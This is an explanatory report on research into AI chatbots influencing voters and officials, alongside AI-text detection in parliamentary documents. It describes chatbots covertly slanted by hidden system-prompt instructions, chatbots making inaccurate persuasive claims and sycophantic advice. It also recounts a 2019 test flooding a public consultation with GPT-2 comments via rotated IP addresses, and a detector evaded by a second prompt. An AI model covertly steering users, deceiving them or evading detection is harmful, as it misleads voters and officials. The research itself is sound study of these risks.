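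The American part involved 2,306 people about two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. That is roughly four times the effect of video advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opponents of the candidate they argued for by about 10 points. One in 25 American participants, and about one in ten Canadian and Polish participants, reported changing their voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

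The largest shift occurred among some 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. The pattern fits the sceptics' expectation that AI matters least where voters have already heard a great deal, since few Americans in late 2024 lacked an opinion of Trump. The countries and contests differed in many other ways, so the pattern does not prove the sceptics right. But most legislation is more like the psychedelics measure than a presidential race, so the figures for American candidates may be a poor guide to how far chatbots could shift opinion on an obscure bill.

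The evidence on who is easiest to persuade is mixed. Scientific American reports that people who knew little about politics changed their views the most in the election experiments. An American experiment on policy issues, described below, found no such difference between people who followed politics closely and those who didn't.

In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-wing candidates, even though both were told to stick to facts. So a campaign that tries to be honest could still mislead voters, especially if its chatbot supports a right-wing candidate.

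### Chatbots against human persuaders

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements, because AI that only matched what campaigns already do would mostly make persuasion cheaper. On immigration, the chatbots moved 20.3% of people on average, and a video of 30 to 60 seconds moved 13.5%. Their minimum-wage video failed to play, so they used a result from an earlier experiment, adjusted it for differences between the participants, and arrived at 13.6% for the chatbots and 5.9% for the video. The chatbots had an advantage in these comparisons because they typically wrote more than 600 words to each person and held people's attention for more than a minute.

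Comparing AI with human persuaders is fairer when both can hold a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite competitive debaters (four of them world champions) and 19 professional canvassers. The best could win £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, but the AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than the canvassers. After the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 individuals in the main experiments was more persuasive than the AI.

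Coaching did not close the gap between the debaters and the AI. Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour sessions in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, but the improvement could be due to chance.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did close the gap. It normally answered in under a second with almost 300 words. When limited to about 55 words after a pause of a minute and a half, as a human might write, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made around 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This matters for the swarms of AI-run accounts that Schroeder and colleagues describe, because an account meant to pass for a person has to write at a person's pace and length, and so loses most of the AI's advantage in any single conversation. Its operator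 can still use the persuasive skill of a champion debater in as many conversations at once as the operator can pay for.

Experiments have also tested whether AI changes what people do. In one, Hackenburg and colleagues let people donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised an extra 21 pence per person and the canvassers an extra 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. Citing earlier work, Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. An opinion poll could therefore miss the influence of a chatbot that changes no one's views but gets people who already agree with a petition to sign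 it.

### Influence that nobody asked for

Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, whereas people using a slanted assistant get no such warning. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment closer to the second situation. The researchers asked 1,523 Americans about policy proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. On each topic, they randomly assigned each participant either to answer immediately or to talk with a chatbot for three minutes first. Participants saw only a chat box, but the chatbots differed. Some had balanced instructions. Others were models whose answers to survey questions leaned left or right on that topic, and some of these also had a hidden instruction to argue for their side.

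On average, people moved 3.5 percentage points towards the position the model had expressed in the survey questions. The hidden instruction accounts for the whole effect, so the average does not show that everyday chatbots pull users towards their own leanings. Models with the instruction moved people 10.6 points more than models without it, and models that behaved naturally had no detectable effect (−0.2 points). One reason may be that their leanings hardly showed, since only half of the natural conversations ended on the side that the survey answers had predicted.

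This is partly reassuring. The researchers set a threshold for a meaningful effect in advance, and their data rule out an effect that large. If their odds ratios are roughly converted into percentage points, the threshold was about 4 points, but the data are still compatible with a true effect of almost 1.5 points, enough to matter in a close vote. Aldahoul and colleagues also point out that people use the same assistant repeatedly, so a small effect might accumulate or be renewed with each use, though nobody has yet tested this.

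The other result is less reassuring because one instruction that the user never saw was enough to produce a shift of about 10 points after three minutes. Any operator can add such an instruction to a system prompt and remove it before anyone asks about it.

Writing tools can influence people even less noticeably, because the resulting text feels like their own. In a study published in Science Advances in March 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this with 2,582 participants. People wrote with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set up to suggest words favouring one side of an issue. The writers' own attitudes moved towards that side, and most of them did not notice the slant. Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift.

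Warnings can work better in an open argument. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that the model's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest version, which also showed OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party, made the conversation 28% less persuasive. A general notice that models can be biased and that AI companies try to correct this had a smaller effect.

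The transcripts suggest why the two experiments disagree. People who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back, whereas someone who accepts half a sentence from an autocomplete has no opponent to argue with and may not realise that there was an argument. If so, warnings would help least where influence is hardest to notice, though this explanation is an inference from two quite different designs.

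Even the successful warning left nearly three quarters of the effect in place. ChatGPT was correcting misconceptions in this experiment, so the people who resisted it kept more of theirs. They also trusted AI less afterwards. A government that warned citizens which party a chatbot favours would weaken the chatbot's good influence as well as the bad.

### Why unnoticed influence is the hardest to catch early

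People usually discover wrongdoing because somebody complains. In the Los Angeles and Grok cases, people could tell that something was wrong. But a person whose opinion has shifted without her noticing does not know there is anything to report. If a pollster asks her whether AI has influenced her views, she will sincerely say no, and the pollster will record her as unaffected.

False claims don't make people suspicious either. In the contest between AI and human persuaders, people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

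Influence can therefore grow without anyone complaining. The first visible sign may then be an election result or a swing in the polls that nobody can explain, which is too late for an early warning. Detecting influence early requires testing the tool instead of waiting for users to complain. Outsiders can test how a model answers, or an operator can randomly assign users a slanted or a neutral version and compare what they believe afterwards. Only the second method measures influence itself, but it requires cooperation from the company that runs the tool, and deliberately slanting an assistant that people rely on would need their consent.

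### From paid participants to the public

Most of these participants belonged to paid online panels, and paid people may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. The donations are evidence against this, since people rarely give money just to be polite, and so is the fact that part of the effect lasted for months. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI was more persuasive than humans in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined. But everyone in those subgroups had agreed to take part, so the results can't be extended to people who would never discuss politics with a chatbot.

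Getting people's attention is a more serious problem. Participants in the 2025 British experiments could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so they were probably interested. In the study by Aldahoul and colleagues, by contrast, there were 391 cases in which a participant given a chat box let the three minutes run out without typing anything. Outside a survey, people are not paid to take part. Rand acknowledges that getting people to talk to a campaign's chatbot is difficult, and both papers led by Hackenburg include the same caveat. This objection applies much less to a slanted assistant or autocomplete, because people already use those for their own purposes.

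The survey setting probably inflates the measured effects too. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a single campaign video changed the views of 13.5% of viewers, but field experiments have found that real campaign contact and advertising barely affect which candidate people choose. Some of this gap exists because opinions on tuition fees change more easily than party loyalty. Still, if the survey method exaggerates the effect of ordinary advertisements, it may also exaggerate the effect of chatbots. The finding that chatbots are more persuasive than advertisements under similar conditions is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how many votes chatbots would change.

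These experiments also did not let participants hear a rival chatbot argue the other side. In a real campaign both parties would have one, and much of the effect might cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that power would then pass to the companies that build the models, which could decide what positions their chatbots will argue for. The effects are also less likely to cancel out if one side doesn't know what the other is doing. An opposition party can answer an advertisement, but it has no reason to answer a hidden instruction in a chatbot it believes to be neutral.

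The effects fade. About a third of the American election effect remained after a month, as did 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect in the British experiments. The longest follow-up, by Hackenburg and colleagues in September 2026, reached people five to ten months after they had talked to an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect, initially 7.3 points, was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after four and a half months. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Aldahoul and colleagues followed up with their participants, so their results cover only the immediate effect.

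A rough calculation shows how fading could matter across an electorate. Suppose the estimated 13% of voters who consult chatbots about their choice each had one conversation with a model that argued for the same side. If the conversations took place just before the vote, average support across the electorate would rise by 0.13 × 12.9, or about 1.7 points on the 100-point scale. If they took place most of a year earlier, it would rise by 0.13 × 1.9, or about a quarter of a point. Both figures are probably too high, for the reasons above, but the ratio between them suggests that monitoring is most valuable in the last weeks before a decision.

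Even effects that fade can matter when a decision is hard to reverse. If a ballot measure passes because of a temporary shift in opinion, the law stays in force after opinion has drifted back. The follow-ups also covered only people who used a persuasive chatbot in a study and then stopped. They didn't measure the effect on someone who asks the same slanted assistant about the news every morning, when the effect of one conversation may not fade before the next begins.

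## Experiments on whether officials recognise AI text and follow AI advice

The participants in those experiments were ordinary citizens. Officials know more about policy, have colleagues who check their work, and are used to dealing with people who want something from them. They also increasingly consult AI. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reports a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, in which 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. AI can influence officials through the messages they receive or the advice they ask for. Researchers have tested both, but rarely with serving officials.

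### A consultation with more machine-written comments than human ones

*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* describes an early test that Max Weiss ran in October 2019. Idaho wanted to add work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and the federal agency in charge was consulting the public on the plan. Weiss took 18,896 comments about similar plans in 17 other states, replaced the names of their cities and governors with Idaho's, and used the comments to further train the smallest version of GPT-2, an early LLM. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read about 2,000 of them, kept the best 1,001, and had a program submit them one by one from an old laptop.

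After 897 comments, the site stopped accepting connections from the laptop's address. The program switched to addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and submitted the rest. By the end of the consultation, it had submitted 1,001 of the 1,810 comments (55.3%). Weiss estimates that such an attack would cost less than $100.

Weiss tested whether online workers could tell machine-written comments from human ones, keeping the 108 who could sort a few obvious examples. Each judged 20 comments, with a bonus for high accuracy. They were right 49.63% of the time, no better than guessing. They flagged 31% of the machine-written comments and wrongly flagged 33% of the human ones. If the agency had used these readers to screen the whole consultation, about 54% of the comments they flagged would have been machine-written, about the same share as in a random sample. Typos, stray capitals and leftover placeholders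 from campaign templates misled the readers, because these came from real people.

These figures are now mostly of historical interest. GPT-2 wrote far worse than current models, but readers have since had years to get used to AI prose. Weiss's readers were also not agency staff, and they spent about 13 seconds on each comment. The site's reaction is more relevant today. Either the agency or a company that delivered its web pages blocked the laptop four days before the consultation closed. This was probably because of the traffic, since nothing in Weiss's account suggests that anyone had questioned the text.

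On 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency about the test and withdrew all 1,001 comments. The agency could identify them from a list of their reference numbers and from short tags that Weiss had added to each one, which a real campaigner would have left out. Many of the comments made arguments like those that had persuaded courts to block similar plans elsewhere, and an agency can judge such arguments whoever wrote them. Others described invented personal experiences, including 35 years as a social worker in Idaho, which an agency cannot assess without knowing whether the person exists.

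### Letters to state legislators

In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested how state legislators respond to AI-written emails. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* describes how students wrote letters from the left and the right on six issues, which GPT-3 then used as models for its own. A program sent 32,398 emails, some by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 legislators. The legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones, according to Blackwood (2023), in *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails*.

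Response rates were almost identical on gun control and health policy. The AI-written emails got slightly more replies on education, though this could be chance. Their response rate was about 4 percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

The overall gap is too large to be chance, so something about the AI-written emails put some offices off, but it is less clear how many offices recognised them. If offices ignored every AI-written email they recognised and treated the rest like the students' emails, they recognised about 11% of the AI-written emails they would otherwise have answered (1 − 15.4/17.3). The true figure could be lower if some offices ignored emails only because they were bland, or higher if some replied to emails they found suspicious. For example, Brookings reports that at least one legislator was suspicious of an AI-written email from "Rebecca Johnson",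 who claimed to be a single father, but if that office replied anyway, its reply counted like any other.

The experiment also did not include emails from genuine constituents. The students wrote their advocacy letters for the experiment, so an office that checked whether the sender lived in the district would have had equal reason to ignore the students' emails and GPT-3's. The experiment therefore measured whether GPT-3 could write as convincingly as a student, and provides little evidence about how well offices detect impostors in general. A reply also doesn't mean that a legislator changed position, since writing one takes a staffer a few minutes and many offices would politely answer someone they disagreed with.

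Afterwards, some legislators told the researchers that they spot fakes by checking whether a letter mentions the local area, and that in very small districts they may know that nobody with the sender's name lives there. These checks work better than judging the prose, but a campaign that uses real residents' names, as in Los Angeles, would pass the name check. Blackwood also reports that the researchers think members of the national Congress would find such local clues harder to use. Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely less on the volume of mail and more on district polls and town meetings. That would make fake letters less useful, though town meetings mostly attract people who already feel strongly.

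### Slanted advice on a budget

An official who asks an AI system for advice gives it more influence than a letter-writer has. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans, to play a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Participants proposed a split, sent it to a chatbot for feedback, discussed it with the chatbot and made a final decision. The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral.

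Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. All four shifts were clearly different from the results with the neutral chatbot, but some smaller shifts in other categories were not.

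About half (54%) of the participants given a slanted chatbot noticed the slant, but Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing protected them. People who said they knew more about AI than most seemed slightly harder to influence. Both findings are weaker than the main result, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice the slant or to know more about AI, and the groups were small. The warnings about ChatGPT's bias described earlier did give some protection, perhaps because people read them before the conversation, whereas someone who notices a slant halfway through has already taken in some of the advice.

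The slant was also hard to see in any single answer. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one, such as appeals to values and authority, but emphasised different topics. The conservative chatbot, for instance, mentioned safety and veterans' sacrifices more often. A mayor reading one such answer would see a reasonable point about veterans, and would have to compare many answers from several systems to notice that the point comes up unusually often.

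The participants were not mayors, and they had no budget office, council or voters to answer to. AI would probably sway a real mayor less on education spending, where positions are well known, than on a technical item that nobody else at city hall has studied. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and the experiment measured only the immediate effect.

### Advice that agrees with the official

*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which serving Dutch police officers used a realistic mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgment, and explaining a recommendation did not make them trust it more. Experiments on judging teachers' performance likewise found no general tendency to defer to a computer over a human expert. But participants more readily accepted a prediction of poor performance, from either an algorithm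 or an expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

This makes an official harder to steer with advice that clearly contradicts what she thinks, but she can still accept bad advice if it fits her expectations. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, so they tend to give advice that fits the user's expectations. AI advice might therefore harden officials' existing views.

The best evidence on that point comes from a study of the general public and is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants consulted a chatbot about decisions that included support for public policies and redistribution. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning. Yet after talking to it, participants made less polarised choices on average, perhaps because even a sycophantic chatbot mentions some considerations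 that the user had not thought of.

People also give AI advice considerable weight when the question has a numerical answer. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 participants made a forecast about a municipal task, received recommendations and then made a final forecast. When they saw advice from both their organisation's AI and a personal one, their first forecast counted for only about a third of their final one. Someone who started at 100 and saw two recommendations of 130 would finish at about 120.

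The researchers also skewed the organisation's AI in the opposite direction to offset an error in the personal AI. This made the final forecasts more accurate but did not eliminate the error. An institution could correct for a slanted outside chatbot this way only if it knew the size and direction of the slant, and most political questions have no correct figure to compare the advice with.

### How well models explain bills

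Advice without any slant can still mislead if the model misidentifies a bill's purpose. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models descriptions of 15 Romanian legislative proposals and asked each model to write the most likely official justification for each proposal five times. Another LLM compared the results with the real justifications and scored them from 1 to 5.

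Three commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored about 4.6 for overall closeness, and three open-weight models from Meta scored between 3.75 and 4.0. All six did best on bills that carried out EU directives or changed procedures, which averaged 4.53, because such bills follow familiar templates. They did worst on proposals with a particular domestic motive, such as a bill to reserve money for one religious institution, which averaged 3.93. For these, the models still wrote fluent reasons but based them on general patterns instead of the actual politics.

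Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but only 4.09 for getting facts right, and its errors included invented article numbers and wrong dates. This combination could mislead a busy legislator. Lucau and Voicu call it a competence trap, because a staffer who sees the right structure and vocabulary has less reason to check the details.

The LLM that marked the answers never gave a score below 3, so the gap between 4.53 and 3.93 is larger than it looks. It also tended to give longer answers higher marks, and the commercial models wrote roughly twice as much as Meta's. The test covered only 15 bills, so the ranking of topics could easily change.

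A high score on the Romanian test also does not show that a model gives good advice. The test did not measure whether a model can tell legislators who gains from a clause, which is what they most need from an adviser. An official justification is the sponsor's case for the bill, and a sponsor with a hidden motive will leave that motive out. Microsoft's Massachusetts bill on schoolchildren's data had a respectable official purpose, and a model that reproduced that purpose perfectly would have told legislators nothing about the bill's connection to Google Docs.

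### What staff notice, and what nobody has tested

Expert staff do notice some AI text. Politico's *AI slop is swamping a House office that drafts US laws* (2026) reports that the lawyers who put bills into legal form for the House of Representatives are struggling with a large number of AI-written proposals, many full of errors and poor wording. Unlike the readers in the Idaho test, these lawyers know what a proper clause looks like, read closely and see many drafts.

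Officials notice AI text because it is bad. They have no reason to suspect a competent AI-written clause, so their complaints are a reliable sign that people are using AI but a poor measure of how much. As models improve, complaints may fall while use rises. An institution that waits for staff to notice something odd will mostly catch careless users.

An institution can test how well its staff recognise AI text. With management's agreement, a researcher could add letters or clauses known to be AI-written to a training batch, then count how many the staff flag and how many human-written ones they flag by mistake. This would give a sensitivity and a false positive rate for the people who do the work. The test would measure only the detection of text, so it would miss any AI influence that staff pass on in their own words.

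Few experiments have tested AI's influence on real officials or legislative staff. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* focuses on government officials in Germany and Switzerland, but its small experiments tested the chatbots rather than the officials. In *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political Communication*, Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) set out to extend Kreps and Kriner's work by surveying the public about what happens once people know that political messages may be AI-written.

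The missing experiment would randomly give legislative staff either a neutral or a slanted assistant, ask them to brief a member on a realistic invented bill, and compare their recommendations. It would also record who noticed the slant and whether a supervisor's review removed it. Researchers can recruit officials for this kind of work. For example, Kalla and Porter (2020) invited 2,346 sitting US legislators to use a dashboard of their constituents' opinions as part of two field experiments. If staff varied as much in their choices as the participants in the mayor experiment, a modest sample of about 90 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift in a budget.

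The study would have to use an invented bill, because slanting advice on a real one would be unethical, and staff would have to consent to a study of AI advice. Both conditions would probably make staff more careful than usual. A clear effect would therefore be strong evidence that a slanted assistant can influence a legislature, while a null result would be harder to interpret.

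## What parliamentary documents reveal about AI drafting

Parliaments publish most of what they produce, so researchers can look for AI text in bills, motions and statements without needing officials to take part in a study. Governments announce some of their AI use, but researchers have to infer the rest from wording, mistakes and copied passages.

### Tools that governments use openly

The best-documented official tool is Consult, which sorted the 50,000 responses to Britain's water review into themes for £240, according to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time, but this comparison favours the tool because it could match either group when they disagreed. The F1 score is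 a fairer measure, combining the share of correct themes that are found with the share of chosen themes that are correct. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other, so the tool was at least as consistent as the people.

Consult could still change the substance of a decision, because officials with 50,000 responses will mostly read the themes. If the tool grouped a rare objection with a common one, the tool's score would barely drop, and officials might never see the rare objection. The review team did read stakeholders' responses by hand, but this probably protects organisations more than it protects a householder with an unusual point.

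How officials count campaign responses also matters. The Independent Water Commission's *Interim summary of responses* includes replies to two campaigns' surveys wherever their questions matched the Commission's own, and notes where this greatly increased the totals. Without that note, a reader could mistake an organised campaign for widespread public opinion, even if the AI had sorted the replies well.

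The European Commission has planned a more ambitious tool. In a 2024 reply to the EU's ombudsman, it described software that would filter hundreds of thousands of comments in 24 languages, translate and summarise them, and assess their tone. Each step could lose information. If the software classified a sarcastic comment as approval, for example, the comment would count for the wrong side. Staff would compare the output with the original comments, but the Commission had no standard procedure for this and left the checks to whoever ran each tool. The Commission also expected the software to detect manipulation by finding unusual numbers of similar answers. That would catch form letters, but perhaps not comments like the ones Weiss submitted in Idaho, which all differed. The tool was still in development in December 2024, according to the European Ombudsman.

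Opponents of a bill in the Italian Senate sometimes try to delay it by submitting huge numbers of amendments that differ by only a few words. Bar-Siman-Tov (2025), in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, mentions a bill that attracted millions. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an association of national parliaments, the Senate's software groups similarly worded amendments almost instantly, and staff then review and correct the groups. A grouping error that staff missed could matter, because changing one word, "may" to "must", turns a power into a duty. The Senate is also exploring software that compares amendments by meaning. It would catch duplicates that are worded differently, but staff would find its groupings harder to check.

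Other tools affect what legislators know about a bill. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a program called Ulysses to analyse and classify legislative material and is adding a chatbot, according to Stokel-Walker. If Ulysses files a document under the wrong heading, staff may never find it. New Zealand's drafting office has tested using AI to write first drafts of explanatory notes, which describe a bill clause by clause. An error in a note doesn't change the law's wording, but members who read only the note would misunderstand the clause they are voting on.

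The Economist (2026) cites a survey in which 44% of American state legislative staff used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier. In Virginia, Governor Youngkin's order was meant to cut regulation by a third, according to McQue. The AI supplier, Vulcan Technologies, also offers software that proposes statutory text. Such a tool affects which rules officials consider repealing, and its replacement wording could narrow a rule they meant only to shorten. Vulcan's chief executive has disputed what McQue wrote about two other clients.

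Kazakhstan's parliament has gone furthest in using AI to draft legislation. In November 2026 it presented a bill on children's online safety that deputies had drafted with the parliament's own platform, AI-Quryltai. Deputy speaker Dinara Zakiyeva said AI-Quryltai had helped develop the bill's measures, including parental controls on all platforms, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*. Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, who heads the parliament's AI laboratory, said that AI does not determine the content of policy. She told the same agency, in *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*, that deputies had reviewed and refined every proposal. Both accounts may be accurate. But if deputies would not have proposed one of the measures without AI-Quryltai, the parliament's openly acknowledged use of AI influenced the bill.

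Most AI use is probably undeclared. Bar-Siman-Tov cites a 2024 survey of 115 parliaments and chambers, in which only 3% said they used AI to draft bills and manage amendments, though 27% planned to use it in lawmaking. He suggests that members may have been using chatbots privately without anyone reporting it. The much higher figure for American state staff is consistent with this, although it comes from a different group a year later.

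### Mistakes that give AI away

Private use is sometimes revealed by accident. In June 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican member of the US House, published an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded:". Luna said that her staff had used AI to correct a draft, according to Realtid's *"Skrämmande": Nu skriver AI amerikanska lagförslag, och de är fulla av fel*. TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* reports that European Parliament staff have received AI-written amendments citing laws that do not exist. One member got wrong legal advice from an AI tool, and the Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove it.

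People also miscite laws but rarely invent them, so clues like these should have a low false positive rate. They also give useful lead time, because a clerk can find them before a vote. Their sensitivity is very low, because anyone who proofreads will remove them.

A rising workload is a vaguer sign of AI drafting. Realtid reports that requests to the lawyers who draft bills for the US House were 72% higher in 2025 than in 2023. Both were the first year of a two-year Congress, so the usual cycle does not explain the increase. But one party held the presidency and both chambers in 2025, unlike in 2023, and that alone could have produced more bills.

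### A detector that shows its reasons

In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) looked for AI text that contains no such slips. They built one detector for British parliamentary texts and one for Swedish.

The researchers needed human and machine texts with similar content. For the human texts, they took 1,400 in each language from 2014 to 2020, before the public had chatbots. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite summarised each text and then, in a new session, wrote a full text from the summary alone, much as it might for a politician who gave it a few notes. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini also wrote English versions, and the final set of English machine texts contained 700 from each model. All the Swedish machine texts came from Gemini. They then split all the texts into paragraphs and dropped those shorter than 30 words.

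The detector adds up evidence from single words and pairs of neighbouring words:

s = α + Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ measures how often word or pair i appears in the text, wᵢ is its weight, and α is a constant. The detector labels a text machine-written if s is zero or more. Each weight starts at (c₁ − c₀)/(c₁ + c₀), where c₁ and c₀ are the number of times the word appears in the machine and human examples, respectively. A word that appears 30 times in the machine examples and 10 times in the human ones therefore starts at (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5. Training adjusts the weights over many rounds to reduce errors, and the researchers keep the version that does best on a set-aside group of paragraphs. The British detector was right 95.0% of the time and the Swedish one 97.2% on further paragraphs not used in training.

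Unlike many commercial detectors, including some used on consultation responses, this one shows exactly which words produced a result. One machine-written sentence about Britain's role in international discussions scored about 13.6. Changing "United Kingdom" to "UK", which human writers used more often, lowered the score to 8.8. Replacing several more words lowered it to 2.94, still on the machine side. When the researchers asked Gemini to make the sentence sound more human, some versions scored about −0.3, so at least in this case a second prompt was enough to evade the detector.

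### What the detector found

Suvanto and colleagues ran the detectors on 4,209 British texts from January 2021 to April 2026 and 13,565 Swedish ones from autumn 2021 to April 2026. They scored each text as a whole, then scored its paragraphs separately and flagged the text if at least one paragraph looked machine-written.

Scoring by paragraph can find a single AI passage in a long document, but it gives the detector many chances to make a mistake. In testing, the British detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of human paragraphs. At that rate, a human-written text with twelve paragraphs would have about a 54% chance (1 − 0.938¹²) of at least one false flag. The researchers therefore counted only paragraphs that scored at least 5 away from zero for British texts and 7 for Swedish ones, where the detector had been right at least 98% of the time. This cut-off also makes evasion easier, since it would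 have excluded the reworded sentence that scored 2.94.

| Texts | Flagged as a whole, first period | Flagged as a whole, latest period | At least one flagged paragraph, first period | At least one flagged paragraph, latest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British (2021; January to April 2026) | 0.13% | 2.12% | 2.35% | 15.45% |
| Swedish (2021–22; 2025–26) | 0.03% | 6.47% | 0.99% | 9.43% |

The British whole-text figure of 2.12% represents only about seven documents, since the published rates imply a total of about 330 texts in early 2026. The Swedish increase is much better supported, because the rate rose in every session and the latest rate corresponds to nearly 200 motions. But the researchers left out Swedish motions of under 2,000 characters, about half the total, and short motions may follow a different pattern. Suvanto and colleagues also warn against comparing the two countries, since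 the detectors differ and AI text may be easier to recognise in one language than in the other.

The researchers searched the texts for the names of chatbots and related terms, then read every match. They found no disclosure of AI use, although the IPU's guidelines recommend that parliaments label AI-assisted documents.

### Who wrote the British texts

Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* presents the findings as being about members of parliament in both Sweden and Britain. That is right for Sweden, where the texts are motions, which members use to make proposals to parliament. But the study's data section describes the British texts as written statements, though later sections also call them motions.

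Ministers use written statements to tell parliament what the government is doing, and their officials usually draft them. One from February 2025 on the UK Parliament website, which launched the water review, refers to "this Government's determination" to deal with the industry's problems. The British figures therefore provide evidence about ministries, but almost none about whether ordinary MPs use chatbots.

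A British written statement often announces a decision that ministers have already taken, so AI wording in it comes too late to change much. But a Swedish member who asks a chatbot to expand three lines of notes into a motion may propose something the notes did not contain. Sweden's parliament would have to set any disclosure rule for its members, whereas the British government could instruct its own staff.

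The university also writes that the detector made only one error on texts from 2021, which is true for each language when it classified whole texts. When it classified individual paragraphs, it wrongly flagged about 18 British statements from that year.

### How many of the flags are right

Those 18 statements show what the raw percentages leave out. Because they predate ChatGPT, nearly all of the 2.35% that the detector flagged in 2021 must be false positives, and similar errors probably continue in later years. The observed rate in any year is a mixture of the two kinds of flag:

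observed rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence, the true share of statements with a machine-written paragraph, gives:

prevalence = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Nobody knows the detector's sensitivity on real statements, which often mix human and machine writing. If it is 90%, the prevalence for 2023 is (4.44 − 2.35)/(90 − 2.35), or about 2.4%. Correct flags would then make up 0.9 × 2.4, or about 2.1 percentage points of the 4.44, so roughly half of the flags that year would be wrong.

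| Year | British statements with a flagged paragraph | Estimated prevalence | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.44% | 2.4% | 48% |
| 2024 | 6.09% | 4.3% | 63% |
| 2025 | 8.09% | 6.5% | 73% |
| Early 2026 | 15.45% | 14.9% | 87% |

The assumed sensitivity hardly affects the last column. If the detector caught only half of the machine-written passages, the estimate for early 2026 would rise to about 27%, but the share of flags that are correct would rise only from 87% to 89%.

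The false positive rate matters far more, and it may not be constant. In 2022 the detector flagged 3.51% of British statements, although ChatGPT was not released until 30 November. The increase over 2021 is about nine statements and could be due to chance. But if 3.51% is the better estimate of the false positive rate, only about 22% of the flags in 2023 were correct, compared with 80% in early 2026.

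Someone monitoring the British figures could not therefore have been sure of a rise in 2023. By 2024 the rate was clearly higher than in the two earlier years, even though more than a third of that year's flags were probably wrong. The trend becomes visible well before anyone can safely accuse an individual minister or official, since even in early 2026 about 7 of the roughly 51 flagged statements would be false alarms.

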